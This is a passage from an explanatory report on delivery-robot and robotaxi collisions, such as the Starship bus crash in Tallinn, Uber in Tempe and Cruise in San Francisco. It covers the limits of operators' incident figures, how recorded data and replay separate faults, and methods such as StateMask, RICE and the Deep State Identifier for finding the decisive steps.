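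Engineering fixes can also slow deliveries. After its crash, Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters, so every delivery that passes a shelter now takes a little longer, even when the robot would have detected the glass.

### What the operators' figures can show

To judge how often robots hurt people, one needs a number of incidents and something to divide it by, such as miles or deliveries. The available figures come from the operators:

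| Operator | Miles or deliveries | Incidents, in the operator's terms | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco | More than 1 million miles | First collision with "a structure like this" | Fox Business |
| Serve | Hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 | No "serious incident" | Miami Herald |
| Starship | Over 6 million miles and 4 million deliveries | No count given | Starship |
| Avride | None given | No public data | The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) |

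Only Coco's figures come close to a rate, at one shelter collision in a million miles. A single event leaves the true rate very uncertain. If such collisions happen at random and at a steady underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million.

Serve's figure has a similar limit. After *n* deliveries with no serious incident, the highest rate compatible with the record, again at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 300,000 deliveries, that is one serious incident per 100,000, so a fleet that makes a million deliveries a year could have ten a year.

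The operators also decide which incidents to count. Coco's figure covers collisions with one kind of structure and leaves out collisions with people. Serve made its claim in March 2026, so if Failure First is right about West Hollywood, Serve did not count trapping a scooter user on the pavement as a serious incident.

Averaging over all miles can also hide danger. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, 50,000 of them in crowds, and has five collisions with people, all in crowds. The overall rate is five per million miles, but the rate in crowds is 100 per million. Collisions per encounter with a pedestrian would be a better measure, but none of these companies reports it.

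Remote operators also make it harder to judge a learned policy by its collision rate, because the policy's failure isn't counted when an operator takes over in time to prevent a collision. A low rate may show that the robots and their operators are safe together, which matters to pedestrians, but it doesn't show how safe the policy would be without an operator.

Incidents can also go unrecorded because people don't know whom to tell. In spring 2026 an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia and, she says, kept coming once or twice more. She had only a scratch. She then spent half a day trying to find out who kept track of such incidents, making about ten phone calls, including to Uber, Avride, a consumer bureau and the mayor's office. The state transport department did have a record, because Avride had reported the collision, the first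 officially reported in Pennsylvania. At federal level, the consumer safety commission suggested contacting the road safety agency, which replied that a pavement robot isn't a motor vehicle.

Residents' own counts don't provide a reliable incident rate. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that Robertson's petition had over 350 incident reports in December 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than 1,000 by the following May. Nobody has verified the reports, and the rise could reflect more robots, more publicity or worse behaviour. Chicago's transport department says the city reviews monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ. Those monthly reports might make it possible to calculate a rate, if they include both incidents and mileage and the city publishes them.

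### Too few failures to learn from

When failures are rare, fewer people are hurt, but engineers have few examples to improve the policy with. They can't deliberately make a robot hit people to collect more, so they have to wait for accidents.

Coco's one collision in a million miles illustrates how rarely failures appear in driving data. At 5 miles per hour, a million miles takes 200,000 hours, during which a robot taking in ten observations a second would produce 7.2 billion. If the ten seconds before the crash contain what went wrong, only 100 of those observations are useful, or one in 72 million. At the same collision rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each driving eight hours a day at full speed, would need 250 days to record one collision and about twenty years to record thirty.

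Pavement blockages happen often enough to learn from, but the robot's records may show only that it stopped, without marking the stop as a failure.

Simulators can generate any number of accidents, but only from situations that someone has thought to include. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the rest "edge cases" and says they are very hard to predict. For example, Kumar says that winter dirt and snow make a glass shelter's walls easier to detect, and that rain can make them transparent again. A simulator in which glass always looks the same would never produce a failure caused by that change.

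With so few examples, it is also hard to tell what went wrong. Kumar suspected that the changing light and the reflections off the glass contributed to the shelter crashes, but he said it was hard to know. Clean glass, a cloudy sky and an awkward angle could each explain the Serve crash, and one crash isn't enough to distinguish between them. The Coco crash happened in similar weather, but a person chose the route, so it is at best partly comparable.

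Engineers can test the explanations for the Serve crash by driving a robot towards a pane of glass in different weather. They can't safely restage the collision with Perez, who was 73, with a real person. A test with a dummy could reproduce the impact, but it would leave out her decision to cross, which she made because the robot had just gone by.

Lawyers for Perez and for Shannon both accuse the companies of using public places to develop their robots. Neither has proved it in court. But whatever a company intends, a failure that happens once in a million miles will probably first appear in ordinary service, and any harm will fall on whoever is nearby.

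## Reconstructing a failure from recorded data

When a failure is too rare to wait for another, engineers have to work from what the robot recorded the first time. If the recording is good, they can run the same software on the same sensor data in an office, a method called replay. Otherwise, they have only bystanders' footage and the company's own account.

### What the robot has to record

| What to record | What an investigator can't establish without it |
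|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as camera images and laser scans | Whether the sensors picked up the person or the traffic signal at all |
| Intermediate outputs, such as detected objects and predicted paths | Which stage of the software went wrong first |
| The movements the software chose, and those the wheels made | Whether the software braked late or the brakes responded slowly |
| Software version, including the network's trained numbers and all settings | Whether a replay uses the policy that failed |
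| Remote commands, and what the remote operator could see | Whether a person or the policy chose a movement |
| Times from synchronised clocks | Which event came first |

Raw sensor data takes up the most storage. One high-definition colour camera recording ten images a second produces about 62 megabytes a second before compression, or 224 gigabytes an hour, and a robot may carry half a dozen cameras. Robots therefore tend to compress their images and keep only the last minute or so, which they save permanently when a trigger fires.

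Compressing images and saving data only after a trigger can both hinder an investigation. The network received the uncompressed image, so a replay from the compressed copy may give a slightly different output. If the trigger is a jolt, a robot will save its data after hitting a bus, but if it blocks a wheelchair user without a jolt, it will overwrite the data a minute later.

Clocks matter because several devices record the same event. A car at 44 miles per hour travels about two metres in a tenth of a second, so a timing difference that small between its camera and its laser scanner puts the same pedestrian in two places. A larger difference can make it unclear who was at fault. If a robot's clock is two seconds off from the traffic signal's, nobody can tell whether the robot set off just before or just after the light turned red.

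### How replay separates three kinds of fault

Suppose the software has two stages. A perception stage *g* turns the observation *o* into a description of the scene, such as "signal red, bus 40 metres to the left". A planning stage *h* turns that description into a movement, so the whole policy is

*u* = *h*(*g*(*o*)).

The investigator first replays the recording unchanged, to see whether the software chooses the same movement again. If it doesn't, something is missing. The version may be wrong, or the replay may have started too late to rebuild the software's memory of earlier images. Once the failure reproduces, three checks follow:

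1. Look at *o* itself. If the image is black, smeared or frozen when a working camera would have shown the signal, the sensor was at fault.
2. Compare *g*(*o*) with the true description *z*, which a person writes down after studying the recording. If the image clearly shows a red signal and the software reported green, the fault lies in perception.
3. Feed the true description into the planner. If *h*(*z*) still sends the robot into the road, the decision was bad even with correct information.

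A failure can involve more than one of these faults. A robot might misread the signal and also have a planner that would have sent it across on red because the road looked empty. Correcting only the misreading would leave the planner's fault in place, so the third check is worth doing even after the second has found an error.

Recorded data doesn't change in response to what the software does during replay. If a new version brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the recording still shows the view from a vehicle that hadn't braked yet. Replay is therefore reliable only until the vehicle's new movements differ from the recorded ones. After that, engineers need a simulator to work out what the sensors would have delivered.

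An end-to-end network makes the second and third checks much harder. Nobody has assigned meanings to its internal values, which often number in the millions, so the investigator has no intermediate description of the scene to compare with *z* and no place to insert *z*. The investigator can still rule out a broken camera and confirm that the network chose the movement, but cannot tell from outside whether the network misread the signal or ignored it.

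Some designers train the network to output the objects it detects alongside its steering command. Investigators can read these detections, but the command doesn't necessarily depend on them. A network could correctly label a signal as red while something else in the image causes the agent to cross.

### The red light in Tallinn

At about six in the evening on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn. Starship Technologies developed the robot, which was delivering for the Estonian company Bolt. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that, according to the city's bus company, TLT, the bus driver and other road users confirmed that the robot's signal was red. The driver braked sharply, several standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot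 and pushed it along the road.

TLT put the number of injured at up to nine, though the injuries seem to have been fairly minor. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, TLT board member Andrei Novikov said that nobody on board asked for an ambulance when the driver offered to call one, and that one passenger complained about their health later. Still, this is clearly a case of indirect harm, since the injured passengers were inside a bus and the robot never touched them.

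Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave reporters an explanation within days. El Cronista lists the inputs he blamed:

- It was dark.
- A lit billboard stood behind the traffic signals.
- From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, which made them harder to tell apart.
- The robot did not handle light properly.
- No vehicles were approaching the robot, which may have influenced its decision to cross.

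Starship gave this account while its internal investigation was still under way. It is plausible and unusually specific for a statement of this kind, but nobody outside the company can check it because Starship has not published the images or the software's outputs. The list also mixes all three kinds of fault.

The wording of the fourth item differs between the English and Spanish reports. The English version of El Cronista's article says that the robot's "light sensor" did not work properly, which describes broken hardware. The Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, has "sensibilidad lumínica", or sensitivity to light, and La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos* uses a similar expression. That could equally mean that the camera worked but the software handled a bright sign against a dark street badly. Aaviksoo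 also told ERR News that the improvements would be mainly to software, which fits the second reading better. The recorded images would settle the question. If a person can pick out the red signal in them, the sensor worked.

The fifth item is odd, because a bus was approaching. The bus may have been hidden or too far away when the robot set off. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres in a little over five seconds, so it could reach a road that looked clear from the kerb before a slow robot finished crossing. Or the software may have failed to detect a visible bus, in which case the robot made two perception errors and the company has described only one.

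Reports of the bus's video conflict on whether the robot stopped. La Nación says the robot braked twice on the crossing and the bus hit it during the second stop. Infobae says the robot crossed in front of the bus without stopping. If it did brake, its software had probably detected something, and stopping in the path of a bus would be a separate error. The recorded wheel speeds would show whether it braked.

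A replay to test Starship's explanation would start several seconds before the robot left the kerb and use the software version it was running that evening. Engineers would check which light in the image the software identified as the pedestrian signal, what colour it reported and with what confidence. If it reported green, the billboard or the lined-up signals could still be the cause, and covering the billboard in the recorded images would test its effect. If it reported red or an uncertain result, the planner sent the robot out anyway, and the billboard doesn't explain the failure. The engineers would also give the planner a red signal and an empty road to test whether the absence of traffic can outweigh the signal.

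Aaviksoo said that Starship's robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries in seven countries and covered 24 million kilometres. He also said that they had already crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times, as Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reports from the news agency dpa. One failure in about 4,000 crossings is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from one in 700 to one in 160,000.

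More importantly, most of those crossings probably weren't comparable. Estonia's clocks had gone back an hour the day before the crash, so the evening rush had only just moved into darkness. If a tenth of the 4,000 crossings took place after dark, and the robot faced a red signal with no traffic in view in a quarter of those, only 100 involved the combination that Starship blames, and one failure in 100 would be an alarming rate.

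The word "successfully" may also obscure earlier errors. A robot that misreads a red signal and crosses an empty road still arrives safely, so a count of arrivals would include it. If Starship has kept the images from those crossings, it could replay them and count how often the software misread the signal without consequence, rather than wait for another accident. That count would be far more informative than the 4,000 figure.

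No findings had appeared a month later. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies only on press reports and links to no regulator or court documents. It notes that Starship routed its robots away from the junction during the investigation. This protects people there, but not at other junctions with a bright sign behind the lights.

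An official of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that the bus's insurer has to compensate the passengers regardless of who caused the crash. If the robot or its operator is found responsible, the insurer can try to recover the payment from the robot's owner. Starship therefore has a financial interest in what its records show, as does TLT, which blamed the robot from the start.

### Remote supervision, and whether the robot fled

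TLT said that the robot left the scene before the police arrived, and Novikov said that it "fled, if you can put it that way". Aaviksoo disputes this. He told ERR News that after the collision the robot contacted an office team, whose task was to move it off the road to a safe place. It then waited by the kerb, staying at the scene for a total of about ten minutes. El Cronista instead reports that the robot stayed for ten minutes and only then contacted the team. If so, a damaged robot might have stood in a busy road for ten minutes.

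The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A bus driver who sees a robot drive off after a crash could well describe it as fleeing, even if it stopped at the kerb a few metres away. The robot's recorded positions would show where it went, and the log of remote commands would show whether a person or the policy was controlling it.

The office team judged the scene from outside the bus. Aaviksoo said the situation seemed clear because the bus had driven away and the team saw no police or rescue vehicles. But the bus had left because its driver and the TLT control centre had agreed to keep the route running during the rush hour. Nothing visible from the pavement would have shown that passengers had fallen. Estonian rules require a robot's operator to notify the emergency services if someone is injured and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. This requirement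 is of little use when the injured people are inside another vehicle.

Aaviksoo also said that people do not constantly monitor the robots, because with several thousand worldwide this would be neither physically possible nor affordable. ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, the Estonian version of the report, adds that each robot does not have its own human monitor. This is hard to reconcile with Starship's earlier statement that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots, and the discrepancy matters for the Arizona case described in the previous section. The company may have changed its practice, or "monitors" may have meant that somebody was available.

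Suppose 3,000 robots are working at once and each needs a minute of help per hour. On average, 50 people would be busy helping, whereas watching every robot all the time would take 3,000. Helping robots only when they call requires each robot to detect that it needs help. A robot that can't tell which signal is its own might call the office, but one that has misread red as green with high confidence has nothing to prompt a call. According to Aaviksoo, the Tallinn robot contacted the office after the bus had hit it.

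Remotely driven vehicles work differently from autonomous ones, and the law can treat them differently too. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* covers a collision in Tallinn on 23 July between a car and a Bliq taxi, which an operator was driving from about 15 kilometres away. Police said the operator stopped at a red light and then continued through the junction, where other traffic hid the taxi from the driver of a vehicle in the bus lane. Estonian law treats the operator as the driver, with full responsibility. The important records for investigating such a crash are the video as it reached the operator's screen, including any delay, and the commands sent back to the vehicle.

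Footage from other vehicles is a useful check on first impressions. A robot and a bus collided in Tallinn in April 2020. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* that the robot company's representative insisted such a thing was impossible, but accepted that the robot had driven into the bus after he saw the camera recordings.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying

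Two older cases show what investigators can do with fuller records. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

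Uber's software was a pipeline, and it had recorded its intermediate outputs. The NTSB could therefore set out what the software had made of Herzberg at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
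| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors worked, and radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. But the perception software kept changing its classification of her. Each time it did, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would.

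Even with the correct label, the software might have mispredicted the pedestrian's path. The NTSB found that its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was coming, but it was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. When the delay ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It was designed to brake hard only when doing so could prevent a collision altogether, so it didn't brake hard to soften the impact.

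Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its software. According to the company's results, which the NTSB reported, the new version detected and correctly classified Herzberg at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before it. Replay can establish the classification result because the car's movements had not yet changed from those in the recording. Where the car would have stopped depends on a model of its motion. The engineers also knew this recording when they revised the software, so the result doesn't show how well the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians.

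The NTSB still named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The board listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor oversight of safety drivers, as a contributing factor. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired. This judgement about who should have prevented the death is compatible with the technical finding that the software misinterpreted what it detected.

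Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash, resumed them on a small scale nine months later, and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### San Francisco, 2023: an impact read as a side collision

The Cruise case turned on what a car did after a collision. At about half past nine on the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that the two companies hired, reconstructed the events in *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024), with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The sequence was as follows:

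1. The Cruise car began to brake but hit the woman at almost 19 miles per hour. She ended up underneath it.
2. The car came to a stop.
3. Its software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. For an impact of that kind, the design told the car to pull over out of the traffic.
4. The car drove forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and dragged the woman with it.
5. It stopped for good when it detected an imbalance among its wheels.

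Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in a wide-angle side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them, so the failure was again in perception, despite adequate sensor data. Moving off after hitting something that the software could no longer locate was a poor design, and would have been even if the software had identified the direction of impact correctly. The planner pulled over because its designers intended it to do so after a side impact, which makes sense after a scrape with another car. Exponent noted that a human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

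The length of the recording also mattered. A few minutes after the collision, the car sent Cruise a clip of about 14 seconds that showed the impact but ended before the dragging. Cruise received a longer video early the next morning. Its first statements to the press described only the impact, and some of its staff kept to that version after learning about the dragging.

When Cruise employees met regulators the next day, they tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive them, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

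California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company stopped operating nationwide. Its chief executive resigned the following month, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that a collision followed by this kind of response, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary testing would probably never have revealed it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety agency a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

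A more recent robotaxi crash involved an error in prediction, the step between perception and planning. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. In its recall report to the federal road safety agency, Zoox attributed the crash to an inaccurate prediction of the other car's movement, and it updated the software in 270 vehicles. The log has to include the predicted path, because an investigator with only the detected objects and the chosen movements would have seen a correctly detected car and a strange manoeuvre, with nothing to connect them.

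## Finding the decisions that led to the failure

Even a complete recording doesn't show which decisions mattered. A robot that chooses a movement ten times a second makes 100 choices in the ten seconds before a collision, and many of them may have made no difference. Step-level attribution means finding the choices that affected the outcome. Steps can differ widely in their influence, as *CARL* (2025) found in language-model agents that gather evidence and then answer a question. Replacing the agent's action at a single step with a newly sampled one hardly changed the outcome at more than half of the steps, but changed it a lot at about a tenth of them.

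### Why the last observation is often too late

The robot may already be unable to stop by the last observation before contact, when the person fills the view and the danger is obvious. An analysis that looks only at that observation may therefore miss the earlier decisions that led to the failure.

Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards somebody who is standing still. Its brakes take 1 metre per second off its speed every second, so its stopping distance is

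*v*² / 2*a* = 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres.

The robot takes an observation every half second, starting from 3 metres away.

| Time | Distance when braking starts | Distance after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.5 m | 0 m |

The decisive moment in the same drive depends on which undesired state the investigator has chosen. If that state is a collision, the robot can brake as late as 0.5 metres, although it then stops with nothing to spare. If the robot has to stay 1.2 metres clear, it must brake 1.5 seconds earlier, by the 2.0-metre observation, because braking at 1.5 metres would leave a gap of only 1 metre.

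With ten observations a second, the robot would make four more observations after its last chance to stop, at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres. Studying those four can't explain why it failed to brake in time. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the robot covers another 0.3 metres before it starts to slow, so its last chance to stop comes earlier. In the half-second example, it has to act by the 1.0-metre observation to avoid contact.

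The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows the same thing at higher speed. The software detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needed about 28 metres to stop, so braking alone could no longer prevent the collision. But braking hard at once would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 miles per hour. The final 1.2 seconds therefore still matter to an investigator who wants to know how the car could have hit Herzberg less hard.

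### Replaying the episode with one action replaced

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) points out that when a language-model agent's action fails, the failure doesn't establish that another action would have done better. Likewise, if a robot drove on and hit somebody, slowing down might not have helped. The direct way to find out is to run the episode again with a different action.

This requires a simulator that can return to any saved moment, the agent's policy, a list of alternative actions and a definition of the undesired state. The procedure is:

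1. Save the full state before each decision, including anything the policy remembers.
2. Return to one of these moments and carry out a different action for one step.
3. Let a policy finish the run, and record whether it ends in the undesired state.
4. Repeat for the other actions and the other steps.

The output is a table of steps and actions that shows which replacements would have prevented the failure.

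*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces collisions back to earlier decisions in a simulation where GPT-6 Astra drives a car on a motorway. The car can change to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. After a collision, the software goes back through the saved decisions and stops at the latest one where some action would still have avoided the crash. It tries each action in four versions of the traffic, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently, so that an action doesn't pass only because of lucky timing. Two simple driving policies each finish the run, and an action passes if at least one of them avoids a collision in every version.

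In one saved event, a vehicle was close in front. Moving to the right lane avoided a collision in all four versions. The other four actions, including slowing down, led to a collision every time, so it would be wrong to conclude that the car should have braked.

Guo and colleagues used a simulator without pedestrians to test how well the car drives when it can consult these saved events. The results are only indirect evidence that the software picks the right steps. In dense five-lane traffic, the car completed 83.3% of runs without a collision. This fell to 78.9% when the advice in its memory came from the language model's own reflections rather than from replays. If each version made 90 runs, as in the main experiments, that is 75 successes against 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

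The choice of policy to finish the run makes a big difference. In the braking example, suppose the robot's own policy takes over again after half a second of braking. If that policy doesn't respond to the person, the robot speeds up and hits them slightly later. The same happens whichever step the investigator replaces, so the replay finds no decisive step at all. If a competent policy finishes the run, the replay finds the last chance to stop. Using the robot's own policy shows whether this robot would have recovered, and using a competent one shows whether recovery was possible. (The states from which the robot's own policy ends in failure within a given time form its backward reachable tube, which a later section covers.)

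Researchers also disagree about which step to pick when replacing any one of several actions would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, keeps the history before a step fixed, corrects the action and re-runs the system from there. It defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error, whereas Guo and colleagues look for the latest chance to escape. Suppose a robot enters a narrow passage as someone comes the other way, and eight seconds later it fails to brake. The earliest error is entering the passage and the latest chance to escape is braking, and an engineer may well want to fix both decisions.

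Looking for the earliest step can turn up decisions that weren't mistakes, though. If the robot had left its charging station two seconds later, the person might already have gone by, but leaving on time wasn't a mistake. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by searching no further back than the latest escapable step, because earlier steps are less closely connected to the collision. Another check is to vary the timing slightly, since waiting at the charging station would prevent the collision only for some timings, while staying out of the occupied passage would prevent it for nearly all of them.

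Replay also takes many runs. Testing five actions with four versions of the traffic and two driving policies takes 40 runs per step, or 4,000 for an episode of 100 steps. The investigator can test fewer steps if the policy that finishes the run finds an escape whenever one exists. In that case, if the robot could still have escaped at one moment, it could also have escaped from any earlier moment by first repeating what it actually did, so all the escapable steps come before all the inescapable ones. The investigator can then test the middle step, discard half of the episode and repeat, which finds the boundary among 100 steps after testing seven of them.

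Without a simulator, an investigator has to work from the recording, in which other people don't react to the robot's new action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits this approach to about the first second after the change, because drivers need about a second to react. That window is shorter than the 1.5 seconds between the two decisive moments in the braking example. Even simulators often simplify how others react. *CRAFT* (2026), which scores alternative actions for a simulated car, has nearby road users continue their current actions for a short time. This is a serious weakness for a delivery robot, because a pedestrian may step forward when they notice it slowing down.

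### StateMask and RICE

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the steps where a random action would lower the agent's total reward, rather than trying particular alternatives. It trains a second network, called the mask, which can replace the agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the mask for replacing many actions while leaving the agent's total reward unchanged. If the trained mask leaves an action alone, that action probably mattered.

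The method needs a simulator, the agent's observations and a way to find out which action its policy would choose. It doesn't need access to the inside of the policy network.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, restate the rule and simplify the training. At step *t* the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ, and the mask outputs *m*ₜ, which is either 0 or 1:

executed action = *a*ₜ if *m*ₜ = 0, or a random action if *m*ₜ = 1.

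The objective is

*J*(θ) = min |η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where θ stands for the mask's adjustable numbers, π is the agent's policy, π̄ is the same policy with the mask's random actions mixed in, and η is the expected total reward.

A mask that never replaced anything would meet this objective perfectly and be useless. StateMask therefore requires the mask to replace a minimum share of the actions. RICE instead assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own. The mask can then only lower the reward, so the gap is smallest when the masked agent's reward is highest. RICE trains the mask to maximise that reward plus a small bonus α for each replacement:

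*R*′ = *R* + α*m*ₜ.

To train the mask, the investigator runs the agent and the mask together in the simulator many times, adjusting the mask to increase *R*′. The investigator then applies the mask to every step of the failed episode and scores each step by the probability that the mask leaves the action unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues evaluated StateMask on ten games and simple control tasks, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II. None of the tasks involved a robot near people. The masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at worst. In a second test, the researchers attacked the agent at the 10% of steps ranked most important by StateMask or by EDGE, an earlier method. In Pong, the attacks lowered the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask's ranking and by 63.0 points with EDGE's.

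The tests are good evidence that the mask finds steps where the choice of action matters, but such a step isn't necessarily a mistake. If a robot squeezes past somebody in a doorway without touching them, the step gets a high score because random steering there would probably cause a collision, even though the robot handled it well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may already be choosing the best action at a step their method marks as critical.

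A more worrying problem is that RICE's assumption can hide the policy's own mistakes. When the policy makes a mistake, a random action may well be better. Replacing the policy's action then raises the reward and also earns the bonus, so the mask learns to replace it and the faulty step gets a low score. StateMask's original objective is less vulnerable because it penalises any change in reward, including an improvement. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues compared this objective with one that only maximises the masked agent's reward, and found that StateMask's gave more accurate explanations for poorly trained agents. The original objective is therefore probably the better choice when an investigator suspects that the policy itself was at fault.

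The best evidence for RICE in driving comes from MetaDrive, a car simulator. In one episode, the agent's car crossed two lanes into the path of another car and later hit it. RICE scored the lane change highest, well before the crash. Retraining the agent from a mixture of normal starting points and high-scoring steps raised its average reward from 10.30 to 17.03. With randomly chosen steps instead, the reward reached only 11.72, which suggests that the scores contain useful information, at least in this simulator. Training the mask took about 25 hours, compared with about 30 for StateMask.

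A mask can only find steps that affect the reward it was trained on. The reward scheme in the first section subtracts 5 points for a collision and nothing for passing uncomfortably close, so a mask trained on it would not learn to mark the decision that brought the robot within 1.2 metres of somebody. The investigator would first have to add a penalty for passing too close.

StateMask can also miss steps whose effects cancel out. If randomising one action lowers the score by 3 points and randomising another raises it by 3, randomising both leaves the score unchanged, and the mask may mark both as unimportant. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the method to several agents acting together, which could help when two robots block each other and neither robot's actions alone explain the blockage.

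### The Deep State Identifier

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, need neither a simulator nor a record of the agent's actions. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, uses videos of many episodes and the outcome of each. It has two networks:

1. A predictor learns to estimate the outcome from a whole video.
2. A detector gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the frames by their weights and passes the result to the predictor.
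3. Training adjusts the detector so that the highly weighted frames are enough to predict the outcome, there are few of them, and the remaining frames predict it badly.

With *s* as the video, *m* as the weights, *G* as the predictor and *L* as its prediction error, the detector minimises

λ₁*L*(*G*(*s* × *m*)) + λ₂Σ*m* − λ₃*L*(*G*(*s* × (1 − *m*))).

The three λs set how much each requirement counts. After training, the detector takes a new video and outputs a confidence score for each frame.

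Liu and colleagues first tested it in a simple grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They trained it on 1,000 successful and 1,000 failed episodes and compared its choices with frames they had marked by hand as critical. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed frames and false alarms, was 80.28%.

They then tried it on Pong, where they disturbed the agent's actions in the 30 frames with the highest scores. This lowered the win rate by 77.67 percentage points when the detector had learned from videos of that same agent. The detector did much worse on agents it hadn't encountered, unless its training videos came from several different agents:

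| How the new agent differed | Fall in win rate, 30 random frames | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63.3 points | 30.7 points | 85.5 points |
| Amount of training | 50.2 points | 30.6 points | 83.7 points |
| Network design | 49.9 points | 39.6 points | 76.5 points |

A detector trained on one agent did worse on another than choosing frames at random. A company that updates its robots' software therefore can't assume that an old detector still works.

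Applying the method to accidents would also be difficult because the detector picks out frames that predict the outcome, and a frame with the robot 10 centimetres from somebody predicts a collision very well. The detector could therefore lead the investigator to the last observation before contact. Ending each video at the last moment the robot could have stopped would avoid this, but finding that moment requires something like action replay.

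The other difficulty is that failures are rare. At the collision rate worked out earlier, a fleet of 100 robots would take almost 700 years to record 1,000 collisions.

### When an early observation acts late

Some policies remember earlier observations. With *h* as the memory, such a policy updates it at each step and then acts on it:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), *u*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ).

The observation that led to a bad movement may come long before it. In the grid world, picking up the key has this kind of delayed effect. The Deep State Identifier gave frames around the opening of an ordinary door a score of 80.65 when the agent already had the key, and 67.13 when it didn't. The detector had evidently learned that picking up the key changes how much a later door matters. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very simple game.

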